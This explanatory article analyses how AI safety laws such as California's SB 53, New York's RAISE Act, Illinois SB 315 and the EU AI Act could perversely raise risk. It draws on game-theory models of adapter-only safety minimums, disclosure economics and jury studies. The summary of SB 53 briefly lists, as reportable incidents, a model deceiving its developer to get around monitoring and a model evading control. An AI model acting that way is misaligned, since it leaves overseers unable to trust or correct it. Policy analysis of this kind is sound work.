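# Ways AI safety rules could perversely increase risk

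## What it means for a safety rule to raise risk

Governments adopt AI safety rules to lower the chance that AI causes serious harm. The most recent rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and mainly require them to publish how they manage risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. California, New York and Illinois have all passed such laws since 2025, and the European Union began enforcing its own rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. Since at least 2023, critics have objected that rules like these can cause harm themselves. Developers, customers and rivals change their behavior in response to a rule, and those changes may leave the public in more danger than having no rule.

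A safety rule backfires when people respond to it in ways that leave total risk higher than it would have been without the rule. A rise in risk from one year to the next doesn't show that a rule backfired, because models grow more capable every few months, and risk could rise steadily even under a law that prevents a lot of harm.

Many objections to regulation are not about rules raising risk. If companies ignore a rule, it fails, but risk stays the same. A rule may be expensive to obey, but the expense affects risk only if it changes what somebody does about safety, for instance by taking engineers away from testing to fill in forms. A rule may also have a gap, which is a harmful activity that it doesn't cover but doesn't cause or increase either. For example, the legal think tank LawAI points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that companies may not have to report an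 incident that does no physical damage. The missing report is a loss, but it would be missing without the Act too. The gap would raise risk only if the Act led companies to do more of the dangerous activity that it doesn't cover.

### The accounting

The change in risk that a rule brings about is its direct effect plus the effect of every response to it:

ΔR = D + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

D is the change in risk if everyone obeyed the rule and otherwise carried on as before. Each r is the change in risk from one response to the rule, and it can be positive or negative. The rule backfires when ΔR is greater than zero.

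Suppose a country would have ten serious AI accidents a decade without a safety rule (all figures here are invented). Its parliament requires an outside test before any model goes on sale. If developers ran the tests and changed nothing else, there would be three fewer accidents, so D = −3. But some developers respond by keeping their strongest models for internal deployment, which means use within the company before or without public release. Nobody outside tests those models, and the longer in-house use adds 1.5 accidents. Some customers switch to a foreign supplier that tests nothing, which adds 1. This is called displacement, because the restricted activity moves elsewhere instead of stopping. Developers who expect an outside test also fix faults earlier, which prevents 0.5. The total change is −3 + 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 = −1, so the country can expect nine accidents instead of ten, even though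 two of the responses add accidents.

Now suppose the switch to the foreign supplier adds 3 accidents instead of 1. The sum becomes +1, so the same rule now raises risk. The result depends on how many accidents the switch adds, and in real cases, usually nobody has measured that.

A safety rule raises risk only if it leads someone to do something more dangerous than they would have done without it, such as dropping a test they used to run voluntarily or handing their users to a less careful supplier. Evasion alone is not enough. A developer that escapes a rule completely does what it would have done with no rule, so evasion can at most cancel the rule's direct benefit.

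A claim that a rule has backfired therefore needs an answer to each of four questions:

1. Does the incentive exist? A careful reading of the rule can often settle this.
2. Did behaviour change because of it? This takes evidence of what people did, and some reason to credit the rule rather than the market or the technology.
3. Did that change raise risk? A company may publish less, or train a smaller model, without anyone being worse off.
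4. Did the increase outweigh the rule's benefit?

Whether a safety rule creates an incentive that could raise risk and whether the rule raises risk overall are separate questions that are easy to confuse. In the comments under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, one reader argued that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk. Others replied that the same law compels companies to publish risk assessments. The first reader answered that the incentive to stay quiet in interviews and blog posts would remain. Both sides had a point, but the first reader was asking whether an incentive exists, while the others were addressing the law's overall effect.

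### The laws in question

California acted first, with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a measure called training compute (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A "large" frontier developer also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

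Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or punish staff who work on these risks for reporting serious dangers to the authorities. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments for each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

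The act sets no minimum level of safety for models. Each large developer picks its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can fine developers that break their published commitments.

All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. These include actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and any death or injury that results from the theft of a model's trained parameters or from loss of control over a model. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful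 human oversight, or a model that evades control.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern with a shorter reporting deadline. Under the New York State Senate's text, a large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement naming its major owners before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. An office within the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can write further rules. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

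The last of these laws is Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and be able to read unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The Illinois General Assembly's earlier text of the bill has the same fines as New York's law.

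| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State's summary of incidents | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | Yearly, first by 1 January 2029 |

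In a commentary for George Washington University, Dunne (2026) says the three laws look deliberately coordinated, with New York adding an oversight office to California's disclosure rules and Illinois adding the audit. John Bailey compares the laws at length in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

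The EU's AI Act applies to a wider range of developers. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a copyright policy, a summary of their training data and other technical documentation, and adds cybersecurity and reporting duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing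 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### Why the balance is hard to measure

Whether the harm outweighs the benefit is the hardest of the four questions to answer, because the events these laws aim to prevent are rare. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent. The chance of a decade without one is then 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent. A law that halved the yearly chance would raise that figure to 90 percent, and a law that doubled it would lower the figure to 66 percent. A decade without a catastrophe is the most likely outcome in all three cases, so it would be little evidence of whether the law had helped.

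Researchers can look at smaller signs of danger instead, but these are hard to interpret. A rise in incident reports could mean that there are more incidents or that companies are reporting more honestly. Tests of the models are not yet a reliable substitute. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticising a proposed federal framework, objected that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even cyber and weapons capability. It also noted that the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" cyber incident, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting them.

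The laws are also very new, and California had not issued its first yearly summary of incidents by early December 2026. The summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, and the underlying reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. California may also change the rules before much evidence comes in. In November 2026 Newsom proposed safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, a cap on AI systems improving themselves and an emergency power to shut systems down, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*.

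Part of SB 53's purpose is to produce evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in bad policy by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. They see SB 53 as a way to learn enough to write better rules later. If they are right, some of the law's benefit will come from those later rules and will not show up in early accident counts.

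The last obstacle is the lack of a comparison group. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and several of these laws tend to cover the same companies. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the American statutes as sharing the same core regulatory template, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Companies outside the laws make a poor control because they are mostly smaller or less advanced. A simple comparison with the time before the law doesn't help much either. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and only what the law adds to that practice counts towards D.

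### Early arguments that AI rules would backfire

The worry predates all of the American laws. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 LessWrong post, is an early statement of it in four short stories. The author describes the stories as archetypes more than predictions, but strongly expects more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes.

In the opening story, a safety researcher worries about a new model's unexplored capabilities. Her manager orders her to fix a minor fault in face recognition instead, because the regulator will not approve the model until she does. The hypothesis is that compliance crowds out more useful safety work. In the next story, a small group asks to use computing power for a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. The regulator refuses, but approves large AI companies and defence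 contractors because the forms suit their kind of request. The claim is that rules favour whatever officials find easy to understand, whether or not it is safe.

The other two stories concern where AI work ends up. In one, the United States shuts down its leading AI companies, researchers emigrate, and within a few years countries that care less about safety have equally powerful AI. The author does not think that exact scenario is likely. In the other, a licensing law outlaws useful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Customers then have to buy from the biggest developers, whose profits pay for still faster progress.

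All four stories involve approvals, permits, bans or licences. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 contain nothing so strong, so the stories are a better guide to proposals like Newsom's than to the laws now on the books. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another LessWrong post from 2023, is a closer match. It predicted that companies would pass off new and more dangerous models as slight improvements on old ones to avoid costly recertification, and compared this with Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. The state laws leave a similar opening. They require new disclosures for a "substantially modified" model, and the large developer's own framework explains how it decides when a change is big enough. But a company that disguised its models this way would be evading the rule, which is no worse than having no rule. One commenter asked whether the post had named any downside compared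 with no regulation. Another pointed out that flying is extremely safe overall, despite the faults in how regulators handled the 737 MAX.

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, blamed governments, arguing that they have strong reasons to think short-term, compete militarily and favour well-organised groups, and little reason to care about harms that fall abroad or after the next election. Rules for private companies would not stop governments from building military AI, so regulation would slow the useful applications while the most dangerous ones advanced rapidly. Tabarrok's precedent was nuclear technology, where states restricted civilian power while they built up arsenals. Tabarrok also warned that well-intentioned rules can end up serving other interests. The environmental movement won the National Environmental Policy Act in the 1970s, and the law now holds up solar and wind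 farms while exempting some oil and gas projects.

David Mathers objected that a government can restrict private developers and fund military AI at the same time, since these are separate decisions. Where military AI depends on commercial research, slowing the companies would slow the military too. The commenter tlevin argued that Tabarrok had shown only that governments tend to regulate badly, not that a particular rule does net harm. To show that, Tabarrok would have to show that failures like the environmental act are a better guide to AI than successes such as the Clean Air Act or the ban on leaded petrol. Tabarrok answered that campaigning for even a narrow, sensible rule spreads a fear of AI that other people can use to promote bad rules.

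That answer points to a problem with defining a backfire by comparing the world with the rule to the world without it. Tabarrok's critics doubted that the world without the rule would be free of regulation. The commenters tlevin and Mjreard argued that if safety advocates stayed out of the debate, legislatures would still pass AI laws, but other interest groups would write them. If they are right, a flawed safety rule could be riskier than no law at all and still be safer than the law that would have taken its place.

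## Safety minimums placed only on companies that adapt a model

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) proves mathematically that a weak safety requirement can leave an AI product less safe than no requirement at all, if it applies only to the company that adapts a model for a particular use. The proof concerns a simplified market, so whether the result holds in practice depends largely on how closely real companies resemble the ones in it.

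Most AI products involve at least two companies. A general developer such as OpenAI trains a model that can do many things, and an adapter turns it into a product for one kind of work. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) gives the example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which make assistants for lawyers by training OpenAI's models further on specialised data (fine-tuning). A government that wants safer legal assistants could regulate the developer, the adapter or both.

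### How the game works

Laufer and colleagues treat the market as a game with two players. The government first announces any minimum level of safety. The general developer then builds a model with safety b₀, and the adapter raises the safety of the finished product to b₁. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety. The developer receives a share d of that revenue and the adapter receives the rest. The players' payoffs are their revenue minus the cost of their own safety work:

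U_G = d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

U_D = (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

U_G is the general developer's payoff and U_D is the adapter's. The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each company. Costs grow with the square of the improvement, so doubling an improvement quadruples its cost. If either company refuses to take part, there is no product and both get zero.

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue evenly, so d = 0.5. Each extra unit of safety then earns the adapter 0.5. An improvement of size x costs x², so its marginal cost is 2x, and the adapter stops when 2x reaches 0.5. It therefore adds 0.25, however safe the model already was. The developer knows this and faces the same trade-off, so it also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company's profit is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

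Now the government requires the adapter's product to reach 0.49, a level it already exceeds. Under this rule, the developer can do no safety work and leave the adapter to supply the whole 0.49, at a cost of 0.2401. The adapter's half of the revenue is 0.245, which leaves it with 0.0049. It complies because that is slightly better than walking away. The developer collects 0.245 at no cost, more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops its safety work, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

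The developer could not have done this without the rule, because the adapter would have added only its usual 0.25 and the developer's half of the revenue would have been 0.125.

By the same reasoning, every minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires at this split. A developer that does nothing earns half of the minimum, which exceeds 0.1875 when the minimum is above 0.375. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to keep investing, and the rule changes nothing. The adapter is willing to do all the work as long as the minimum is no higher than 0.5. The loss of safety is largest at the bottom of the range, falling from 24 percent at a minimum of 0.38 to 2 percent at 0.49.

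A minimum above 0.5 cannot backfire, because any product that reaches the market has to meet it and is therefore safer than the unregulated product. The developer may still leave most of the work to the adapter. With a minimum of 0.6, for example, the developer invests only about 0.05. If the minimum is above 2, the two companies cannot both cover their costs, so there is no product.

### How general the result is

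Theorem 3.1 in the paper extends the example to every game of this form, assuming a single measure of safety, quadratic costs, a positive price for safety and a revenue split that gives both companies a share. In these games, there is always a minimum that is lower than the safety level the product would have reached anyway, but that backfires if the government applies it only to the adapter.

The proof sets the minimum slightly below the unregulated level of safety. If the developer cuts its own safety work so that final safety falls to the minimum, it loses only a little revenue, but it saves a larger amount because the adapter has to take over a substantial part of the work. Whenever the gap is small enough, the saving exceeds the lost revenue.

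The theorem guarantees that some minimum will backfire, but the range of minimums that do may be narrow. The danger is greatest where developers have the most bargaining power. If the developer in the example takes a fifth of the revenue, only minimums between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire. If it takes four fifths, the range runs from about 0.30 to 0.5.

The developer's drop to zero investment also depends on the revenue split staying fixed. In their proof for the 0.49 minimum, Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate the split after the government announces the rule, and the companies choose the one with the highest combined payoff. The developer then takes about 88 percent of the revenue and invests 0.245, almost as much as before. Final safety still falls to 0.49, and the adapter's payoff falls to zero.

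In a revised version from June 2025, Laufer and colleagues let the companies invest in performance as well as safety. They proved that some weak minimum on the adapter still backfires if both companies would invest in both qualities without a rule. If customers pay nothing for safety, the companies supply none without a rule, so a rule cannot reduce it.

That condition limits how far the result applies to catastrophic risk, because the mechanism has little effect on kinds of safety that customers don't reward. A law firm will pay for an assistant that invents fewer court cases, but it has much less reason to pay for a lower chance that the underlying model helps a stranger build a weapon.

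### Minimums on both companies

The paper's second result is more favourable to regulation. If the government requires safety of at least 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, both companies meet those minimums exactly. Final safety doubles to 1, and each company's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

Both companies would gain from these higher investments, but an agreement to make them wouldn't hold without a rule, because the adapter moves last. Once the developer has invested 0.5, the adapter does best by adding only 0.25, which gives it 0.3125 and leaves the developer with 0.125. The developer foresees this and doesn't invest 0.5. A minimum on both companies solves the problem by making each one's promise enforceable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

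The paper's Theorem 3.2 generalises the example to any game of the same form where both companies receive some revenue. In any such game, the government can raise both companies' payoffs by setting the developer's minimum slightly above its unregulated investment and raising the minimum for the finished product by twice as much.

The table compares several rules, using the same costs and an even split.

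| Minimum | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.38 on adapter | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.0456 |
| 0.49 on adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 on adapter | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on developer | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 on developer, 1 on adapter | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

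A strict minimum on the adapter alone achieves as much safety as the rule for both companies, but it leaves the adapter with no profit. A rule for the developer alone never backfires in this game, but rules that cover both companies still can. If the government required 0.1 from the developer and 0.45 from the finished product, the developer would cut its investment to 0.1 and final safety would fall to 0.45.

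### Whether real companies would respond this way

The result depends heavily on how adapters respond to a less safe model. In the game, each unit of safety earns the same revenue however safe the product already is, so an unregulated adapter always adds 0.25 units. Without a minimum, a developer that does less safety work therefore ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. The minimum forces the adapter to make up the difference, so the developer no longer loses that revenue.

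*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models adapters differently. One developer supplies several competing adapters, and safety comes from collecting training data, with each extra batch preventing fewer accidents than the last. An adapter keeps collecting data until the next batch would cost more than it saves, so it brings the AI system to the same level of safety whether the developer has done a lot or a little. A minimum below that level has no effect because adapters would exceed it anyway. A higher minimum never reduces anyone's investment, although a very strict one may lead adapters to stop using AI.

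The two analyses also differ in how developers earn money. In Tsoy's, adapters negotiate a fee after seeing how safe the model is and pay less for one that needs more work, so the developer bears part of any cost it passes on. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the developer takes a share of revenue and bears none of the adapter's costs.

Actual payment terms don't match either model exactly. According to Qian and colleagues, developers usually charge adapters by volume, both for fine-tuning data and for later use. If a safer product attracts more use, the developer has some reason to invest in safety, much as it would with a revenue share. If use doesn't depend on safety, the developer has no such reason, so it has little safety investment to cut when adapters face a minimum. Fine-tuning fees could discourage the developer from investing in safety, since it may earn more when its customers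 have to do more safety training.

Competition between developers would make the backfire less likely. Under the 0.49 minimum, the adapter earns almost nothing, but it accepts the deal because it would otherwise earn zero. A rival developer could offer it a model with safety of 0.25 at the same even split. The adapter and the rival would then earn 0.1875 each, and the first developer would lose its customer. A developer can therefore free ride most easily when its customers would find it hard to switch.

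Incomplete compliance, however, could make things worse. Suppose half of the developer's business comes from adapters that ignore the 0.49 minimum or work in fields it doesn't cover. The developer then does best to invest 0.125. The adapters that comply still reach 0.49, but the others add their usual 0.25 and reach only 0.375. Average safety is about 0.43, lower than if every adapter complied. This calculation extends the paper's example and is not one of its results, but it suggests that a rule for one industry could make products in other industries less safe.

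The assumption that safety is a single number is harder to assess. It lets an adapter make up for any safety work the developer leaves undone. In practice, an adapter may be unable to find a weakness in a model that another company trained. If the government's test also misses the weakness, the product could pass while being more dangerous than the game predicts. If the test catches it, the adapter can't sell the product until the developer does the work it skipped. The game also assumes that adapters never make a model less safe, but Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning for performance can weaken a model's safeguards.

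The players in the game have no reputation to protect and pay no damages when their product hurts someone. Legal liability may not solve the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard argument from the economics of accident law, that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the rules don't hold liable will tend to invest too little in preventing it. It adds that product-liability rules are difficult to apply to the provider of a defective model.

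But making the developer liable for the final outcome would not stop the minimum from backfiring in the game. Suppose each extra unit of final safety also saves the developer 0.25 in damages. Without a minimum, the developer invests 0.375 and final safety is 0.625. Any minimum on the adapter between about 0.44 and 0.625 still backfires, because the developer avoids damages even when the adapter prevents the accidents. To prevent this, liability would have to depend on the developer's own care, which would make it work more like a minimum on the developer.

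The exact shape of the cost curve seems less important, since Laufer and colleagues expect almost the same proof to work if costs rise with the cube of an improvement or a higher power. The game also ends after one round, so it leaves out how a weak rule affects later laws. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a post on LessWrong, notes that weak rules could make strong ones easier to pass or reduce support for them, and finds the evidence unclear.

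### Regulating uses or regulating models

These results bear on a long-running dispute over whether AI law should regulate uses or models. Supporters of regulating uses argue that the adapter knows its customers and is among the last to change the product before it reaches them. A hospital's note-taking software and a grammar checker may share a model but pose very different dangers. Supporters of regulating models reply that the developer's early choices affect every product built on its model. Rules for adapters alone may also burden small firms while leaving out the large companies that shape the technology.

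The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) says that, in general, the more precisely policymakers identify a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it, the more effective their rules are likely to be. Laufer, in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, argues that looking for a single best-placed actor overlooks how a rule for one company changes what the others do. He compares a rule that covers only companies that adapt a model to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. The suppliers could relax their own checks, knowing that the restaurants must do the final one.

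His argument doesn't entirely defeat the principle. If Tsoy's account of adapters is more accurate, a weak rule for the best-placed company is merely useless, and a stronger one helps. Even in the game, a minimum above the unregulated safety level makes the product safer no matter which companies it applies to, as long as they stay in the market. The mistake is to set a low minimum for adapters and assume that developers won't change their behavior in response.

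The closest real proposal to an adapter-only rule is the legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026. According to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, it recommends barring states from regulating AI development, restricting the use of AI for things that would be legal without it, or holding developers liable when other people use their models to break the law. David Sacks, a venture capitalist before he joined the White House, had previewed this position. It matches the view of Silicon Valley investors that broad liability would discourage investment, according to Digital Health Insights.

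The framework meets half of the game's conditions. It would shield developers from state rules, but it sets no safety minimum for adapters and would limit the states' power to set one. States could still enforce generally applicable laws against developers, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the law firm Alston & Bird lists fraud prevention and consumer protection among the powers that states would keep. The backfire would occur only if Congress adopted the framework, a safety minimum for adapters survived or followed it, and that minimum fell just below what the market already provides.

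The main AI safety laws passed so far resemble the game even less. California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois place their duties on frontier developers. The EU's AI Act covers both developers and adapters, though its rules for high-risk systems are still to come.

There is no observed case of this backfire. Laufer writes that the model "is not a measure of any existing law", and the paper contains no data on what companies spend on safety. It proves that the incentive exists under stated conditions, which answers the first of the four questions for an adapter-only rule that meets those conditions. Showing that behaviour changed would require evidence that a developer reduced its safety work because its customers became subject to a minimum. The EU's high-risk rules may offer a chance to look for such evidence, since they will add requirements for particular uses on top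 of the duties developers already have.

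## Carmakers and hacked companies that had reason to avoid written risk findings

The new state AI laws mainly require companies to disclose information, which could raise risk in a different way from a weak safety minimum. A company that has to publish whatever it learns about a danger may decide not to look for it. Economists have modelled this response. American carmakers and hacked companies have faced a similar incentive, because both had reason to fear that a written account of a risk would be shown to a jury.

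### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares two rules for firms that sell products whose risks are unknown. Each firm can pay for a test that shows how much harm its product is likely to do. Mandatory disclosure requires the firm to publish the result, while voluntary disclosure lets it withhold a bad one.

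Suppose a firm earns 10 if a test shows its product is safe, 4 if the test shows it is dangerous, and 6 if it doesn't test (the figures are invented). The two test results are equally likely. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 7 on average, which is 1 more than it would earn without testing. It comes out ahead on average, even though it must publish bad results, because knowing the result lets it set a better price.

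Under voluntary disclosure, customers can't tell whether a silent firm has skipped the test or is hiding a bad result. They trust it less than a firm they know hasn't tested, so a silent firm earns only 5.5. A firm that tests earns 10 half the time and 5.5 the other half, an average of 7.75, so the test is now worth 2.25. If the test costs 2, the firm runs it only when disclosure is voluntary.

The test's value rises by 1.25. Of this, 0.75 comes from the firm's freedom to hide a bad result, which raises its earnings in that case from 4 to 5.5. The other 0.5 comes from customers' suspicion, which makes staying untested less profitable.

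In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms with bad results can stay silent because outsiders can't distinguish them from firms that never tested. If all firms knew their own risks, suspicion of silent firms would give the safest of them a reason to publish, then the next safest, until only the most dangerous stayed quiet.

Less testing does not necessarily cause more harm, because mandatory disclosure ensures that customers hear about every danger firms find. Under voluntary disclosure, firms find more dangers but keep them secret, so customers gain only extra good news. Some people who would have avoided an untested product learn that it is safe and buy it. In the model, voluntary disclosure therefore helps mainly by increasing worthwhile purchases, not by reducing accidents. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, but they found no simple condition that determines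 which one is.

They do give a reason to expect too little testing when disclosure is mandatory. A firm usually captures only part of what its customers gain from knowing the risk. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test is worth half as much to the firm as to society.

The model also leaves out repairs. Firms choose how carefully to make the product before they test it, so a bad result can put customers off but can't lead to a safer design. The answer changes if the firm in the example can spend 3 to make a dangerous product safe and then sell it as safe. A bad result then leaves it with 7 instead of 4, which makes the test worth 2.5 under mandatory disclosure. The firm will therefore pay 2 for the test even though it must publish the result.

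If the repair costs 5, the test is worth only 1.5 under mandatory disclosure, so the firm won't pay 2 for it. If the test costs 1 instead, the firm runs it under either rule, but after a bad result it makes the repair only if it has to publish. The repair leaves it with 5, which is more than the 4 it would earn from a product that everyone knows is dangerous, but less than the 5.5 it could earn by keeping quiet. A duty to disclose can therefore reduce the number of tests and still lead firms to fix more of the faults they find.

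Polinsky and Shavell point out that the problem would vanish if the government could regulate testing perfectly, because a firm that had to run the right tests could not protect itself by staying ignorant. But regulators know too little to specify every useful test. For example, American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must check how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

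### Negligence and strict liability

The effect of a disclosure duty also depends on who pays when a product hurts someone. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Firms in the model take exactly the required care, so they never pay, and customers bear the harm. Customers still want to know how dangerous the product is, and the results above hold.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about the risk, so a published test result doesn't affect sales. It then makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. The firm still has a reason to test, because it needs to estimate its liability costs to set the right price. If customers can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals, the firm also has a reason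 to publish bad news, since their precautions reduce the harm it must pay for.

This equivalence holds only if the firm pays full compensation, so it fails for harms too large for the firm to pay for. The model also assumes that courts judge a firm's care correctly. In a real trial, lawyers can use the firm's own research as evidence that it knew about a danger and did nothing. This gives the firm a reason to avoid written findings even if no law requires it to publish them.

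### What juries did to carmakers

In July 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages on top of $107.6 million in compensation. A speeding drunk driver had hit the back of a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, and the resulting fire severely burned a woman, her four children and a family friend. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports that a 1973 memo played a central role in the case. In it, an engineer named Edward Ivey valued each death at $200,000 and calculated that preventing all deaths from fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank away from the bumper would have cost $8.59.

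Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, argues that juries punish companies for analysing risks at all, and that companies learn to stop. But the GM verdict is a poor test of this argument, because GM's analysis was poor and the jurors were judging a bad decision as well as the memo behind it. GM had valued lives at roughly what courts awarded to bereaved families, which mostly reflects lost income. At the time of the trial, economists put the figure at about $7 million per life, based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Viscusi calculates that, with that figure, moving the tank would have been worth $77 per car, about nine times what it cost.

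In an experiment reported in Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), 489 people eligible for jury service each read one version of a story about a fatal car accident. In the main versions, the company had decided against a change to the car's electrical system that would have cost $40 million, or $400 per car, and prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since corrected the design. Participants received standard jury instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

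The versions differed in how the company had reached its decision. In one, it did no analysis and believed that any risk was small. In another, it weighed the cost against the lives at stake and valued each life at $800,000, much as Ford and GM had done. In a third, it used $3 million per life, the figure federal car-safety regulators used at the time. The change would have cost $4 million for each life saved, so the decision not to make it met the regulators' standard.

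Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, describes a smaller follow-up with 206 people, meant to find a version that jurors would accept. In one version, a staff engineer did the analysis but the company ignored it. In the other, the company explained that similar studies had led to stronger doors and other improvements, and that it had spent the money on changes that might save more lives at less cost.

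| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85 percent | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per life | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million per life | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis that the company ignored (follow-up) | 89 percent | $3 million |
| Analysis with an explanation of its value (follow-up) | 76 percent | $1 million |

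The company that valued lives most highly received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors took its figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message. The finding on the size of awards is firmer than the one on their frequency. According to the original paper's abstract, analysis also made punitive damages more common, but Viscusi wrote in 2015 that it did not affect how often they were awarded.

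Even when the company had avoided analysis, 85 percent of participants still wanted to punish it, though by a smaller amount. A company that stops studying risks also misses chances to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits, and Viscusi concedes that ignoring safety problems may cost more than dealing with them. The experiment shows that written analysis can be expensive in court, but not that a company would save money overall by skipping it.

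In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a published reply to the original article, MacCoun accepted the results for the sake of argument but doubted the explanation. Viscusi had blamed hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. MacCoun pointed out that the accident happened in every version of the story. The versions differed in the company's reason for not spending the money. Viscusi had no evidence that people who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely.

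The results could instead reflect a clash between the values behind risk analysis and ordinary ideas of blame. Many people think it is worse to sell a car after putting a price on the deaths than to sell it believing the danger is slight. The company that did no analysis believed the danger was slight, so the versions differed in what the company knew as well as in how it decided. Jurors who awarded $101 million in an earlier GM case, about a truck that burned after a collision, gave a similar reason. They repeatedly told a journalist that GM "knew".

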